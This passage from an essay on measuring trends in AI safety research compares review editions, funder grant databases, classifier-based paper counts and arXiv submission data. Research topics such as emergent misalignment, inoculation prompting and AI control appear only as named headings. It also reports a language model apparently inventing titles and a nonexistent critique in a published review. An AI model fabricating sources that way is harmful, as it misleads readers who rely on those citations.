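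The searches began in a small English-language community centered on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2023 the compilers did not look for academics who don't describe their work as alignment. They made some effort to find them in 2024 and much more in 2025, when their search terms included "steerability", a word some academics use instead of "alignment". Topics that academics favor will therefore seem to grow between editions, while topics discussed mainly on the forums will seem to shrink. This could matter for both framings, since agent foundations and the early persona essays depended heavily on forum posts.

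The reviews also give agendas equal space whatever their size. In 2023, prosaic alignment (roughly 1,000 people) and "boundaries / membranes" (one person) each had one entry. By 2025, the compilers had divided iterative alignment into work during pre-training and work after it, and the staff estimate was "more than 500 in some sense". The area probably neither grew nor halved, although the number of headings suggests growth and the staff estimates suggest it might have halved.

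Some of the information comes from the researchers themselves. FOCAL, an AI game theory lab, supplied the only criticism listed under its own agenda. After publication, a member of the causal foundations team told the compilers that the team had 4 to 8 full-time people, depending on how doctoral students' part-time work is counted. In 2024 Alex Altair replaced a staffing estimate of 1–10 for Altair's own group with an average of 2. Researchers are usually the best source on their own staffing. But they also choose how to describe their work, so a group that adopts fashionable vocabulary may carry it into the review.

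Other readers found mistakes. Steve Byrnes noticed that the 2024 list omitted his one-person agenda, which had been in the 2023 list and was still active. The compilers put it back. Another reader found the Center for AI Safety twice in the accompanying spreadsheet. A commenter from AE Studio reported that *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) listed three of AE Studio's outputs with correct links but invented titles, and included a critique that did not seem to exist. The commenter blamed a language model. The compilers had used language models to extract details and sort papers but wrote the review themselves. An analyst should therefore save a dated copy of the review, read the comments and open a sample of the links.

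The compilers said in 2023 that they expected the post to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. Arb Research warns that its review mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough for a paper, and that being left out is not strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant. It also says its taxonomy is specific to 2025.

Neither series has an edition for 2022, because Larks stopped after 2021 and Leech started in 2023. People often date the move toward personas to that missing year, when *Simulators* appeared. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, fills a little of the gap. It estimates that Team Shard, which studied how values form inside a learning system, had 4 to 6 people, compared with an estimate of 4 for shard theory in 2023. But it is a single overview, written by other people with their own rules,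 so it can't supply a baseline for the whole field.

### What a change between two editions can establish

A listed output is good evidence that someone published work of that kind by a given date. The ten outputs under "Agent foundations" refute the claim that the specialty had died out by 2025. An agenda's absence from a review is much weaker evidence that nobody was working on it, as the case of Byrnes shows.

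A large change can be stronger evidence of a shift in research if it is too big to be explained by a more thorough search and the work could not have existed earlier. Emergent misalignment meets both conditions. Dividing its 17 outputs by 2.2 to adjust for the more thorough search gives about eight, compared with none the year before, and researchers first reported the effect in 2025. Character training meets neither condition as clearly, because the same adjustment reduces its 13 outputs to about six and people had been writing about simulated characters since at least 2022.

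Staff ranges are usually too wide to show whether an agenda has grown or shrunk. For weak-to-strong generalization, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, the compilers estimated 10–50 people in 2024. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) gives an estimate of 2–20. Because the ranges overlap, the agenda may have lost most of its staff or may have had 15 people in both years.

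Labels that stay the same across editions are more useful. In both 2024 and 2025, the compilers used a fixed list from 2023 to record which problems each agenda might help to solve. In 2024, about 20 of the 65 entries (31%) had the label for the difficulty of specifying human values. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives that label to 24 of 70 agendas (about 34%). So the share of agendas aimed at this problem hardly changed, even though the compilers replaced the top-level categories and split or merged many agendas that year. The labels are the compilers' best guesses, and counting them also gives a one-person project the same weight as a department.

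When a heading disappears, tracing the researchers named under it can show what happened. Shard theory had its own entry in 2023 and 2024 but no heading in 2025. Two of its researchers, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, appear that year under "Inoculation prompting", which deliberately prompts mild misbehavior during training to keep it from spreading. The compilers had already noted in 2024 that shard theory had become more of an experimental agenda. This is evidence of a real change in the two researchers' work that comparing headings could not have provided.

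To measure shifts across the whole field, someone would have to recode the roughly 1,300 links in the three editions by a single rule. A language model and a few human checkers could do this, and Arb Research has published its data, including about 3,300 candidate links from 2025. Recoding the candidates too would show whether the final selection favored one framing. But it would not add the work that the lighter searches of 2023 and 2024 missed, so those years would need a new search with the 2025 method.

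## Using grant databases

Grant databases are better evidence about money than the annual reviews, because the amounts come from the funders rather than from compilers' guesses. But they leave out what companies spend on their own research, and they describe a grant's purpose in a few words at best. They can show fairly reliably that funders gave more to AI safety. Readers will find it much harder to learn from them whether the money went to persona-framed or maximizer-framed work.

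### What the funders publish

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Each entry in its grant databases gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases include the vast majority of its grants. The rare exceptions are grants where publicity could endanger the grantees or undermine their work, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. Policy work is therefore probably more likely to be missing than experiments on language models. Entries usually appear within a few months, though Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first.

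From 2012 until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also wrote a brief summary of most grants. For later grants, coders may have little more than the title. An analyst who codes the earlier grants from summaries and the later ones from titles will find an apparent decline in any topic that titles tend to omit. Coding every grant from its title avoids this problem, and recoding the earlier ones from their summaries then shows how much the titles leave out.

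The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until its managers decided in 2026 to close it. Its parent organization keeps a public database that lists the fund, grantee, project summary and amount for each grant (*EA Funds has a public grants database*). The database covers public grants only, and staff generally add entries soon after paying. It replaced reports in which the managers explained their reasons for each grant. Those reports were more informative but slow to appear.

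The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* copies SFF's list, which gives each recommendation's round, source of money, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. Applications for the 2026 round closed between April and July, with results due from September to November, so the list can lack the newest projects for half a year. Recommendations also don't always lead to payments. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes pledges, introduced in 2025, to match outside donations up to a limit, so a charity that finds no other donors gets nothing from such a pledge.

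Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, publishes the most detail: the full proposal, the money raised and the public comments. Leech (2024) sought funding there for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*. Manifund manually added a $10,000 outside donation to that project's page, so a project's total can change after the proposal appears. Manifund's tags are less useful. Proposals tagged "Long-Term Future Fund" include a trip to a mathematics olympiad and an Oregon ballot initiative to ban the slaughter of animals, and several have raised nothing. An analyst should keep only projects that received money and classify them without relying on the tags.

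Some funders publish hardly any individual grants. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, reports on its private funds directly to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects.

Government programs raise a different problem, because the announced budget may cover much more than research. Stephen McAleese, one of the Shallow Review's compilers, discusses several in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce whose work included communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation. One reader put $20 million of this into a table of safety funding for 2024, but said it was unclear how many years the money covered. McAleese left it out of his own table for that year. It is safer to wait for a list of awards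 than to estimate research funding from an announced budget.

The choice between counting dollars and counting grants matters even more here than it does for other sources. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for donors and applicants from mid-2026, gives both figures for four funders in 2025. (The averages and shares follow from its figures.)

| Funder | Dollars | Grants | Average grant | Share of dollars | Share of grants |
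|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | 89% | 39% |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | 8% | 15% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | 2% | 5% |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | 1% | 41% |

Counting dollars mostly shows what Coefficient Giving funded. Counting grants gives Manifund's small projects slightly more weight than everything Coefficient Giving funded. Neither measure represents the field well, so an analyst should report both and also show each funder separately.

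### Saving copies and removing double counts

The first step is to download each funder's own list and keep a dated copy, because funders revise old entries. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* reproduces an entry that originally covered three grants totaling $408,971 and was revised in September 2025 to about $444,000. Combined databases are convenient but can add errors. When the *EA Grants Database*, which gathers several funders' lists by script, opened in February 2026, users noticed that its smallest grants looked like parsing errors and that Coefficient Giving's entries stopped in September. The site's creator fixed both problems, but an analyst who downloaded the data in the first few days could have concluded that Coefficient Giving had stopped making grants.

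Funders also give to one another, so the next step is to remove money that appears twice. McAleese reports that LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and estimates that LTFF spent about $4.3 million on AI safety that year. Adding the two funders' totals could therefore count up to $3.1 million twice. For a question about kinds of research, it is best to keep LTFF's grants and drop the transfer, because only LTFF's entries describe the projects.

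*Historical EA funding data* (2025), by Jacco Rubens, surveys funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Rubens combined four funders' databases and, to avoid counting grants twice, removed Open Philanthropy's grants that also appeared in GiveWell's database. An earlier analyst had apparently removed every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy among its donors. Rubens objected that this removes too much, because some of those grants also included other donors' money.

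Double counting will be harder to avoid in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) plan to spend about $2.8 million of its remaining balance on existing applications and longtermist projects. Much of this will go through Lightcone Commons, a new joint platform where funders who like the same project split its cost. If three funders each list their part, the dollar total is still correct, but one project is counted as three grants. Analysts should match entries by recipient and purpose before counting them.

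The closure also interrupts a long data series. LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025 alone, so LTFF hardly affects dollar totals. In grant counts, though, its disappearance could look like a collapse in support for independent researchers. Adding the new fund's grants to the old series would help, but the new fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. The combined series would therefore show a rising share for AI even if applicants' and managers' preferences had not changed.

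### Multi-year grants and one very large grant

Funders usually record a grant under the date of the award, although the recipient may spend the money over several years. The effect is largest when one grant is much bigger than the rest. Suppose that a database has 40 grants worth $20 million, of which two, worth $1 million together, are for persona-framed work. The funder then adds one $10 million grant for a persona project. (The figures are invented.)

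| | Persona-framed | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars before | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Dollars after | $11 million | $30 million | 37% |
| Grants before | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Grants after | 3 | 41 | 7% |

A single decision by one funder makes it look, in dollars, as if more than a third of the field had turned to personas. The 7% figure understates the shift, because $10 million can employ many more researchers than an average grant in this database.

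Spreading the grant over its term reduces the distortion. If the $10 million covers four years and the others cover one year each, the project receives $2.5 million for the first year, and the persona share of that year's dollars is 3.5 / 22.5, or 16%. If the funder makes 40 more ordinary grants like the first 40 the following year, the persona share counted by award date drops from 37% back to 5%, although the same team is still working on the same project. With the grant spread out, the share stays at 16%.

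To do this, the analyst needs to know how long each grant lasts. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces a summary of a $4.1 million grant to Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The summary gives the grant's length as two years, which isn't clear from the title and amount alone. For grants made after Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries, the recipient's announcement may be the only source for the length. Kairos, which develops people and organizations for the field, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. That award is larger than the roughly $46 million that McAleese estimates Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023.

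Large grants also make averages misleading. McAleese found that the average Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was $1.67 million, while the median was about $257,000, so most of the money must have gone to a minority of recipients. An analyst should recalculate the dollar share without the largest grant to see whether that grant alone accounts for the trend.

Counting grants can mislead, because the number depends partly on paperwork. The three grants for situational awareness research went to three organizations but supported one project, led by Owain Evans. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, has two entries for the InterACT Lab at Berkeley, one for a payment to the university and the other for a payment to a supporting charity. It is better to count projects than payments where the grant descriptions make that possible.

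### Coding by purpose

Grant titles in the same list may reveal little about the work funded. Among 25 entries from 2025, no title mentions personas, characters, utility functions or goals, and one title is just "AI Safety Research". Nine entries are plainly for governance, advocacy or training, so they don't belong in the total when the claim is about research. Another entry has no amount.

General support is the largest obstacle. Three of the 25 entries are for general support, and two more are wholly or partly for operating costs. Together, these five account for about $10.8 million of the $27.9 million listed, or 39%. Organizations tend to prefer money they can spend as they like, and funders have good reason to give it to organizations they trust. As a result, the largest and most established groups are often the hardest to code.

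One solution is to classify recipients instead of grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) does this for the 89 organizations in that year's round, assigning one or two causes to each based on its website. Its minimum for AI, $28.2 million, counts only organizations that very probably did mainly AI work. Its maximum, $30.6 million, adds the full grants to organizations that did some AI work. The average of the two is $29.4 million, or about 86% of the round's funding.

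The average is reasonable there because the range is narrow, but it would be a poor measure of persona-framed work. If a funder gave $28 million, of which $11 million was general support and $1 million was clearly for persona-framed projects, the persona share could be anywhere from 4% to 43%. The midpoint, 23%, would be a poor estimate because it would depend almost entirely on how much the funder gave as general support. The analyst should publish the range, then try to narrow it by reading what the larger recipients produced.

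Grants should be classified by what the organization was working on at the time. The compiler of the SFF tally had seen many former grantees move into AI, so he or she considered only the previous two years of each organization's work. Classifying 2020 grants from those organizations' current websites would hide the move, because they would seem to have been working on AI already.

LTFF's summaries are often better, since many describe one person's project. One entry from around 2023 is for continuing work on "model psychology", about two years before the Shallow Review used that term as a heading. But even a clear summary describes only planned work. The grants for Evans's research were for testing whether models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. Evans later co-authored work with Betley on emergent misalignment, which many people now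 explain in terms of personas. Classifying the grants as persona research because of that later result would suggest that funders chose a framing they could not have known about.

### Adjusting for late entries

Grant totals for the most recent months will look too small because some grants are published late. The first version of Rubens's analysis, from November 2025, found a steady decline since 2022 in grantmaking connected with effective altruism. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Rubens added estimates for late grants, grants that would never be public, and other missing funders, and withdrew the conclusion. The corrected totals for 2024 and 2025 are more complete, but Rubens warns that they are no longer comparable with the totals for earlier years, which did not get the same corrections.

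Rubens had also tried to estimate GiveWell's full-year total by doubling its grants from January to June. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* similarly doubles the increase in Longview's published total, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. This gives about $350 million for 2026. Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first, and it counts any unusually large early grant twice.

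A better method uses the dated copies. If the analyst knows what fraction of a quarter's grants had appeared by a given time in the past, the estimate is:

estimated total = amount visible now / fraction normally visible by now

Suppose that three months after a quarter ended, past copies of the database contained 60% of the dollars eventually recorded for that quarter. If the database lists $30 million for a new quarter at the same stage, the estimated total is $50 million.

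The fraction of grants already listed may differ between types of recipient. Open Philanthropy reported that in 2023 the median time from conditional approval to payment was 52 days for universities, 25 for other US nonprofits and 23 for individuals. It discusses publication with grantees after paying them, so university grants probably appear about four weeks later than the others. In another invented example, a database lists $8 million of university grants and $16 million of nonprofit grants, which are 40% and 80% of the eventual amounts. The university share appears to be 33%, but it will be 50% once the full $20 million for each group is listed. If university researchers favor one kind of work, the delay alone can look like a shift away from it. An analyst without several dated copies of the database would do better to leave out the latest six months or so.

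No such correction can recover grants that a funder never publishes. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. The *Bulletin* found $400 million in public AI safety grants, but the remainder includes both other causes and any unpublished AI grants, and we can't tell how much went to each. By contrast, the Transformative AI Fund plans to leave private grants out of its database but include them in the breakdowns it publishes each quarter, which would let analysts compare the public and private portfolios at least roughly.

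### What the existing tallies show

People have measured the field by its funding since at least 2017, when *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gave an overview of the field's composition and cautioned that outputs and people might matter more than money. Later tallies can show how much money went to AI safety, but not how it was divided between persona-framed and maximizer-framed work.

McAleese's estimate of AI safety funding is the most detailed for 2024. It covers funding for research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI and leaves out nearer-term concerns such as fairness and privacy. McAleese downloaded the grant databases, added estimates for funders without complete records and arrived at a total of $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million. Another $10 million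 came from a US National Science Foundation program, although Open Philanthropy had paid for a quarter of that program's two-year budget.

The funders in the *Bulletin* gave about $554 million in 2025, if one adds up its column of figures. Put next to McAleese's total, this suggests that funding grew fivefold in a year. Some of the growth is real. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50%, and the *Bulletin* reports that Longview's more than doubled. But the two tallies differ in at least three other ways:

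- The *Bulletin* includes Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and a fund called AISTOF, which together account for $110 million and have no rows in McAleese's table.
- McAleese updated the 2024 figures in January 2025, before many of the late entries could have appeared. The *Bulletin* is from the middle of 2026, when the 2025 data had had at least six months to fill in.
- The *Bulletin* counts all public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. For SFF it gives $35 million, which is roughly the whole 2025 round, including biosecurity and other causes.

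The sixfold rise in Coefficient Giving's own figure, from $63.6 million to $400 million, therefore probably overstates the growth in its spending on AI, though that growth may still be large. Measuring it would require applying the same rule to both years, using copies of the database taken the same number of months after each year ended.

SFF's figures are somewhat easier to compare. AI received about 66% of SFF's grants in McAleese's tally for 2024 and about 86% in the SFF tally for 2025. The compiler of the 2025 tally also had the impression that SFF had moved toward AI from a more varied portfolio, but had not studied earlier years in the same depth. Different people coded the two years, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though its direction is probably right. This shift between causes could have happened without any change in the kinds of safety research SFF supports.

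### Whose choices the grants reflect

A grant requires a researcher who wants to do the work and a funder willing to pay for it, and the funder often chooses the subject first. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, invited work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that are hard for people to check). In McAleese's table for 2024, about a fifth of the total came from programs that set their subjects in advance: $9.9 million from OpenAI's program, $10 million from the National Science Foundation and $3 million from an industry fund focused on testing models. A rise in grants for these subjects shows that funders wanted the work and that enough researchers were willing to do it, but not that researchers would have chosen it otherwise.

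Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *Bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications, but Tallinn publishes a list of priorities, such as limits on the speed of AI development and hardware controls. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names most of the twelve people who evaluated that year's applications across a main track and separate tracks for fairness and freedom. A change of evaluators or tracks could alter the portfolio without any researcher changing direction. Administrative rules can also affect which grants are made. One departing LTFF manager described gradually avoiding some kinds of grants, including some to individuals and companies, because they created legal work and risk for the parent organization.

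When a funder announces an interest in personas, researchers have a reason to use the word in their proposals, whether or not they change their plans. The purpose descriptions in grant databases are therefore weaker evidence of how researchers frame their work than the research they go on to produce.

Rejected applications would also be useful, because the number of grants can change greatly without a similar change in the number of people applying. McAleese notes that LTFF accepted about 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. Funders rarely publish rejected proposals, but Manifund leaves unfunded ones on its site. Coding its funded and unfunded proposals by the same rule, separately for each year, would show whether more people were proposing persona-framed work or donors had only become more willing to fund it. The result would apply only to Manifund's applicants, who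 are not typical of the field.

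## Counting papers, preprints and citations

Papers show what researchers did, whereas grants mostly show what they planned to do. Papers are also numerous enough to count by year, and each has a title, a date, authors and usually an abstract. But an analyst first has to find the safety papers among a far larger number of other AI papers. The usual methods are to search for keywords, follow citations, or train or prompt a model to classify the abstracts.

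### Keywords

A keyword search takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it, but it also finds papers that use the words in another sense. Silva and Oduro reclassified some of the safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's keyword-based collection as general machine learning, and many of those were matches of this kind. "Conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, keeps a program from overrating actions it has little data about.

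Disagreement also varied by conference. The two classifications agreed on 96.6% of the papers they shared from FAccT, an ethics conference, but on only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Part of the gap comes from Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety. Still, adding a conference to a keyword series probably changes the series' error rate as well as its size.

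Common words can also suggest the wrong framing. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, ranked the words in its selected papers by how frequent and distinctive they were. "Agent" and "control" stood out. The review connects them with safe reinforcement learning, where an agent is any program that learns by acting, but a reader could mistake them for evidence of maximizer-framed work.

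Search terms for personas are at least as troublesome. Chatbot designers have long used "persona" for a short profile that a chatbot should stick to, and other researchers have models play personas in games or simulated surveys. "Character" also appears in papers on handwriting recognition and on models that process text letter by letter. "Emergent misalignment" has hardly any other use, but papers that use it can be counted only from 2025. The invented figures below show how much the choice of term could matter.

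| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Change, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persona-framed safety papers | 20 | 40 | 80 | Fourfold rise |
| Papers containing "persona" | 100 | 400 | 800 | Eightfold rise |
| Papers containing "persona" that are persona-framed safety work | 10 | 20 | 40 | Fourfold rise |
| Papers containing "simulacra" | 6 | 8 | 4 | Fall by a third |
| Papers containing "emergent misalignment" | 0 | 0 | 60 | Rise from nothing |

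The search for "persona" makes the growth look twice as large as it was, because the number of papers on role-play and dialogue grew faster than the number of safety papers. An analyst could correct this by reading a random sample of each year's results. About 10% of the results in 2022 and 5% in 2026 would be relevant, which gives estimates of 10 and 40 papers. The sample would not include papers that the search missed, which here are half of the total each year. To estimate how many there are, the analyst would have to read safety papers that don't contain the word.

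Excluding every paper that mentions role-play or dialogue would remove many of the papers the analyst wants, because persona-framed research often describes a chatbot as playing a role.

"Emergent misalignment" is a good search term for tracking one finding, but not for tracking a framing already in use years earlier. Almost any result from before 2025 must be a false match, so researchers can use the early results to check the search for errors.

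A published count should include the exact query, the fields searched and the date. One reasonable query for titles and abstracts is persona* AND ("language model*" OR LLM*), where the asterisk matches plurals and other endings. The analyst should also run at least one alternative query and publish the trend from each.

### Citation clusters

Researchers who use different words for the same problem may still cite the same earlier work. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives this as a reason for grouping papers by citation, but warns that the resulting clusters don't match topics neatly. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs the Map of Science, which sorts over 287 million publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map. A program forms the clusters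 from citation links and text similarities, without anyone choosing the topics beforehand.

CSET has used such clusters to study safety research. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, CSET's researchers identified eight clusters with a little over 15,000 papers, and output was growing significantly in every area. The researchers acknowledged that the reward learning category included robotics work unrelated to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. Their categories, which also included robustness and interpretability, are too broad to separate persona-framed from maximizer-framed work.

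The map's filter for AI safety is broader still. It returns every cluster in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years are about safety. A cluster of 1,000 recent articles can qualify with only 100 about safety, and counting the whole cluster would then overstate the amount of safety research tenfold. It is better to use clusters to find candidate papers and then apply the inclusion rule to each one.

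Clusters are least suitable for measuring a portfolio shift. The map is a snapshot that doesn't record how clusters have split or merged, and ETO advises against using it to explain how a field's composition has changed. Counting the papers in one of today's clusters by year would probably exaggerate growth, because an old paper belongs to the cluster only if its citations or wording connect it to the others. Work that later researchers forgot, or that used an older vocabulary, may fall outside it.

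### Machine classification

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew by 312%, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. These figures come from a classifier described in ETO's *Documentation* for its database of scholarly articles. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by title and abstract. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them matching keywords or dates, used the rules to roughly label a larger set, and trained the classifier on those rough labels.

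In a test, 73.1% of the articles that the classifier accepted were about safety, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles. Applying the first figure to the full database would make about 12,000 of the 45,000 accepted articles mistakes, but this estimate is unreliable because the test set was unusually rich in safety articles. ETO's scores imply that they made up about 31% of the set and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others. At that error rate, it would have accepted more than a tenth of all AI articles. It accepted only about 2%, so it must make far fewer such mistakes on ordinary AI articles, though the test can't show how many.

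The use of dates is a bigger problem for studying trends. Publication year may help to identify safety papers, since most of them are recent. But if a recent date makes an article more likely to be labelled as safety research, some of the measured growth comes from the date rules. Retraining the classifier without those rules would show how much.

The classifier follows a definition that covers explainability, unwanted bias and robustness. ETO's *How we define AI safety* says the definition normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to include articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. The essays that introduced the two framings mainly reframed a problem, so a count based on this classifier could miss a change of ideas until people began running experiments based on it.

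ETO's editions don't form a continuous series either. *Still a drop in the bucket* attributes about 13,500 articles, 30% of the total, to authors at American organizations. ETO's *AI safety*, a later table covering 2019 to 2024, lists only 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, because the same table shows American output growing by 66% over the years it covers. The drop must come mainly from changes to the data, and ETO introduced more accurate data on authors' affiliations between the two editions. The later table also stops at 2024, too early to include any research on emergent misalignment.

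Language models can follow a more detailed definition than ETO's classifier. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used one to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It found 2,328 safety papers. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences include the same three, and the two sets of results are close:

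| Year | Safety papers, ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Share of all papers | Safety papers, three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |

The two projects provide good evidence that safety's share of conference papers rose sharply after 2023, but they are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly identical sets of four categories. The share at ICLR and ICML was 8.3% in the first half of the 2026 conference season.

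The two counts differ, however, on which area of safety research was most common at the start. Interpretability dominated Silva and Oduro's 2020 baseline, but in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro excluded robustness work on narrow vision models, which probably explains much of the difference. The three conferences also had only 105 safety papers in those three years, so decisions about a few dozen borderline papers could change what the field appears to have moved away from.

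By 2025 the numbers were large enough for firmer conclusions. Silva and Oduro found that robustness, defenses, control of capabilities and threat modeling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. They describe this as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Someone looking only for personas and maximizers would have missed this change, which is the largest in their data.

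Much of the growth also came from people outside the established safety organizations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched safety papers for mentions of listed safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. The list is incomplete and the search missed some connections, but these gaps are probably too small to reverse the result. Newcomers may therefore account for much of the change in the mix of topics at conferences.

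### Growth and limits on arXiv

Peer review delays conference papers and excludes a good deal of work, so many analysts prefer arXiv, the website where AI researchers usually post their papers first. But raw arXiv counts have become hard to compare across years.

Writing for the site in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools that make some research tasks faster and easier. If the average researcher now produces more papers, the number of papers can double without any increase in people or working time. A topic whose papers doubled between September 2024 and September 2026 only kept pace with the site.

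On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out new rules and improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, notes that rejected submissions count toward it and that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that total submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, about 4% more than in September.

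Submissions might still have risen further without the limit. telescoper (2026), a researcher's blog, points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns, which people who work alone can't do. If individuals wrote most of the maximizer-framed papers and teams wrote most of the persona-framed ones, the limit alone could move the shares toward personas. Since arXiv names each paper's submitter, an analyst can check this by recounting earlier months with at most two papers per submitter.

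An earlier change may matter more for conceptual work. In the fall of 2025, arXiv announced that review articles and position papers in computer science would have to pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reports that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but that moderators used to admit them at their discretion. An essay arguing that language models are best understood as characters might have appeared on arXiv in 2024 but not in 2026, while a report of an experiment on the same idea would have appeared in either year. Counts of arXiv papers would then appear to show a shift from argument to experiment, even if researchers were writing as many essays as before.

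Any graph of arXiv counts that spans these dates should have them marked. An analyst can also check whether the trend was already visible before the fall of 2025.

### Shares of all AI papers

Dividing by the total number of papers removes some of the general growth, but the result depends on which total one uses. According to Avasthi, submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years in which submissions to the whole site doubled. Suppose that persona-framed papers tripled in those two years. Their share of all arXiv papers would have risen by half, while their share of the AI category would have fallen by more than half.

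The totals also include many articles unrelated to safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about 10% of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 had a medical application, and that yearly output of such articles grew by 213%. If medical researchers published less about AI, safety's share of AI research would rise even if safety research stayed the same.

The number of articles on large language models grew even faster, by 886%. A topic that depends on language models could have grown almost tenfold between 2019 and 2024 by keeping its share of language model research. Most persona-framed work, unlike maximizer theory, needs a language model to study. Comparing the number of persona-framed papers with the number of all language model papers would help show whether researchers became more interested in personas or only had more language models to study.

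A shift within safety research is best measured as a share of all safety papers found by the same method in the same places. AI tools could distort even this share if they speed up some kinds of papers more than others. For example, having a model answer questions as twenty different characters is easy to automate and can produce many similar papers. Conferences offer some protection, because acceptance rates at the three large ones generally stayed between 20% and 30%, but the number of papers they accepted still grew from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025.

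Readers can calculate several totals without paying for a database. OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly work, and CSET offers a downloadable file that adds its own subject labels to OpenAlex's records, including predictions of which works concern AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, these labels come from the same classifiers as ETO's other counts. They therefore share the same broad definition of safety and the same errors.

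### Forum posts and missing citations

All these methods work best for research that ends up as a formal paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts account for much of safety work. Some subjects hardly appear in its conference data. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 27 are on agent foundations, 9 on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and 2 on the welfare of AI systems. These counts are weak evidence of how much people work on such subjects elsewhere.

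If researchers start publishing more of their work as papers instead of forum posts, a count of papers will rise even when the amount of work stays the same. In an invented example, people produce 40 pieces of persona-framed work in 2022 and another 40 in 2026, all of them forum posts or papers. Papers make up 4 of the pieces in 2022 and 30 in 2026, a more than sevenfold increase. This shift could easily happen as a subject becomes respectable, or as independent writers take jobs where papers help their careers.

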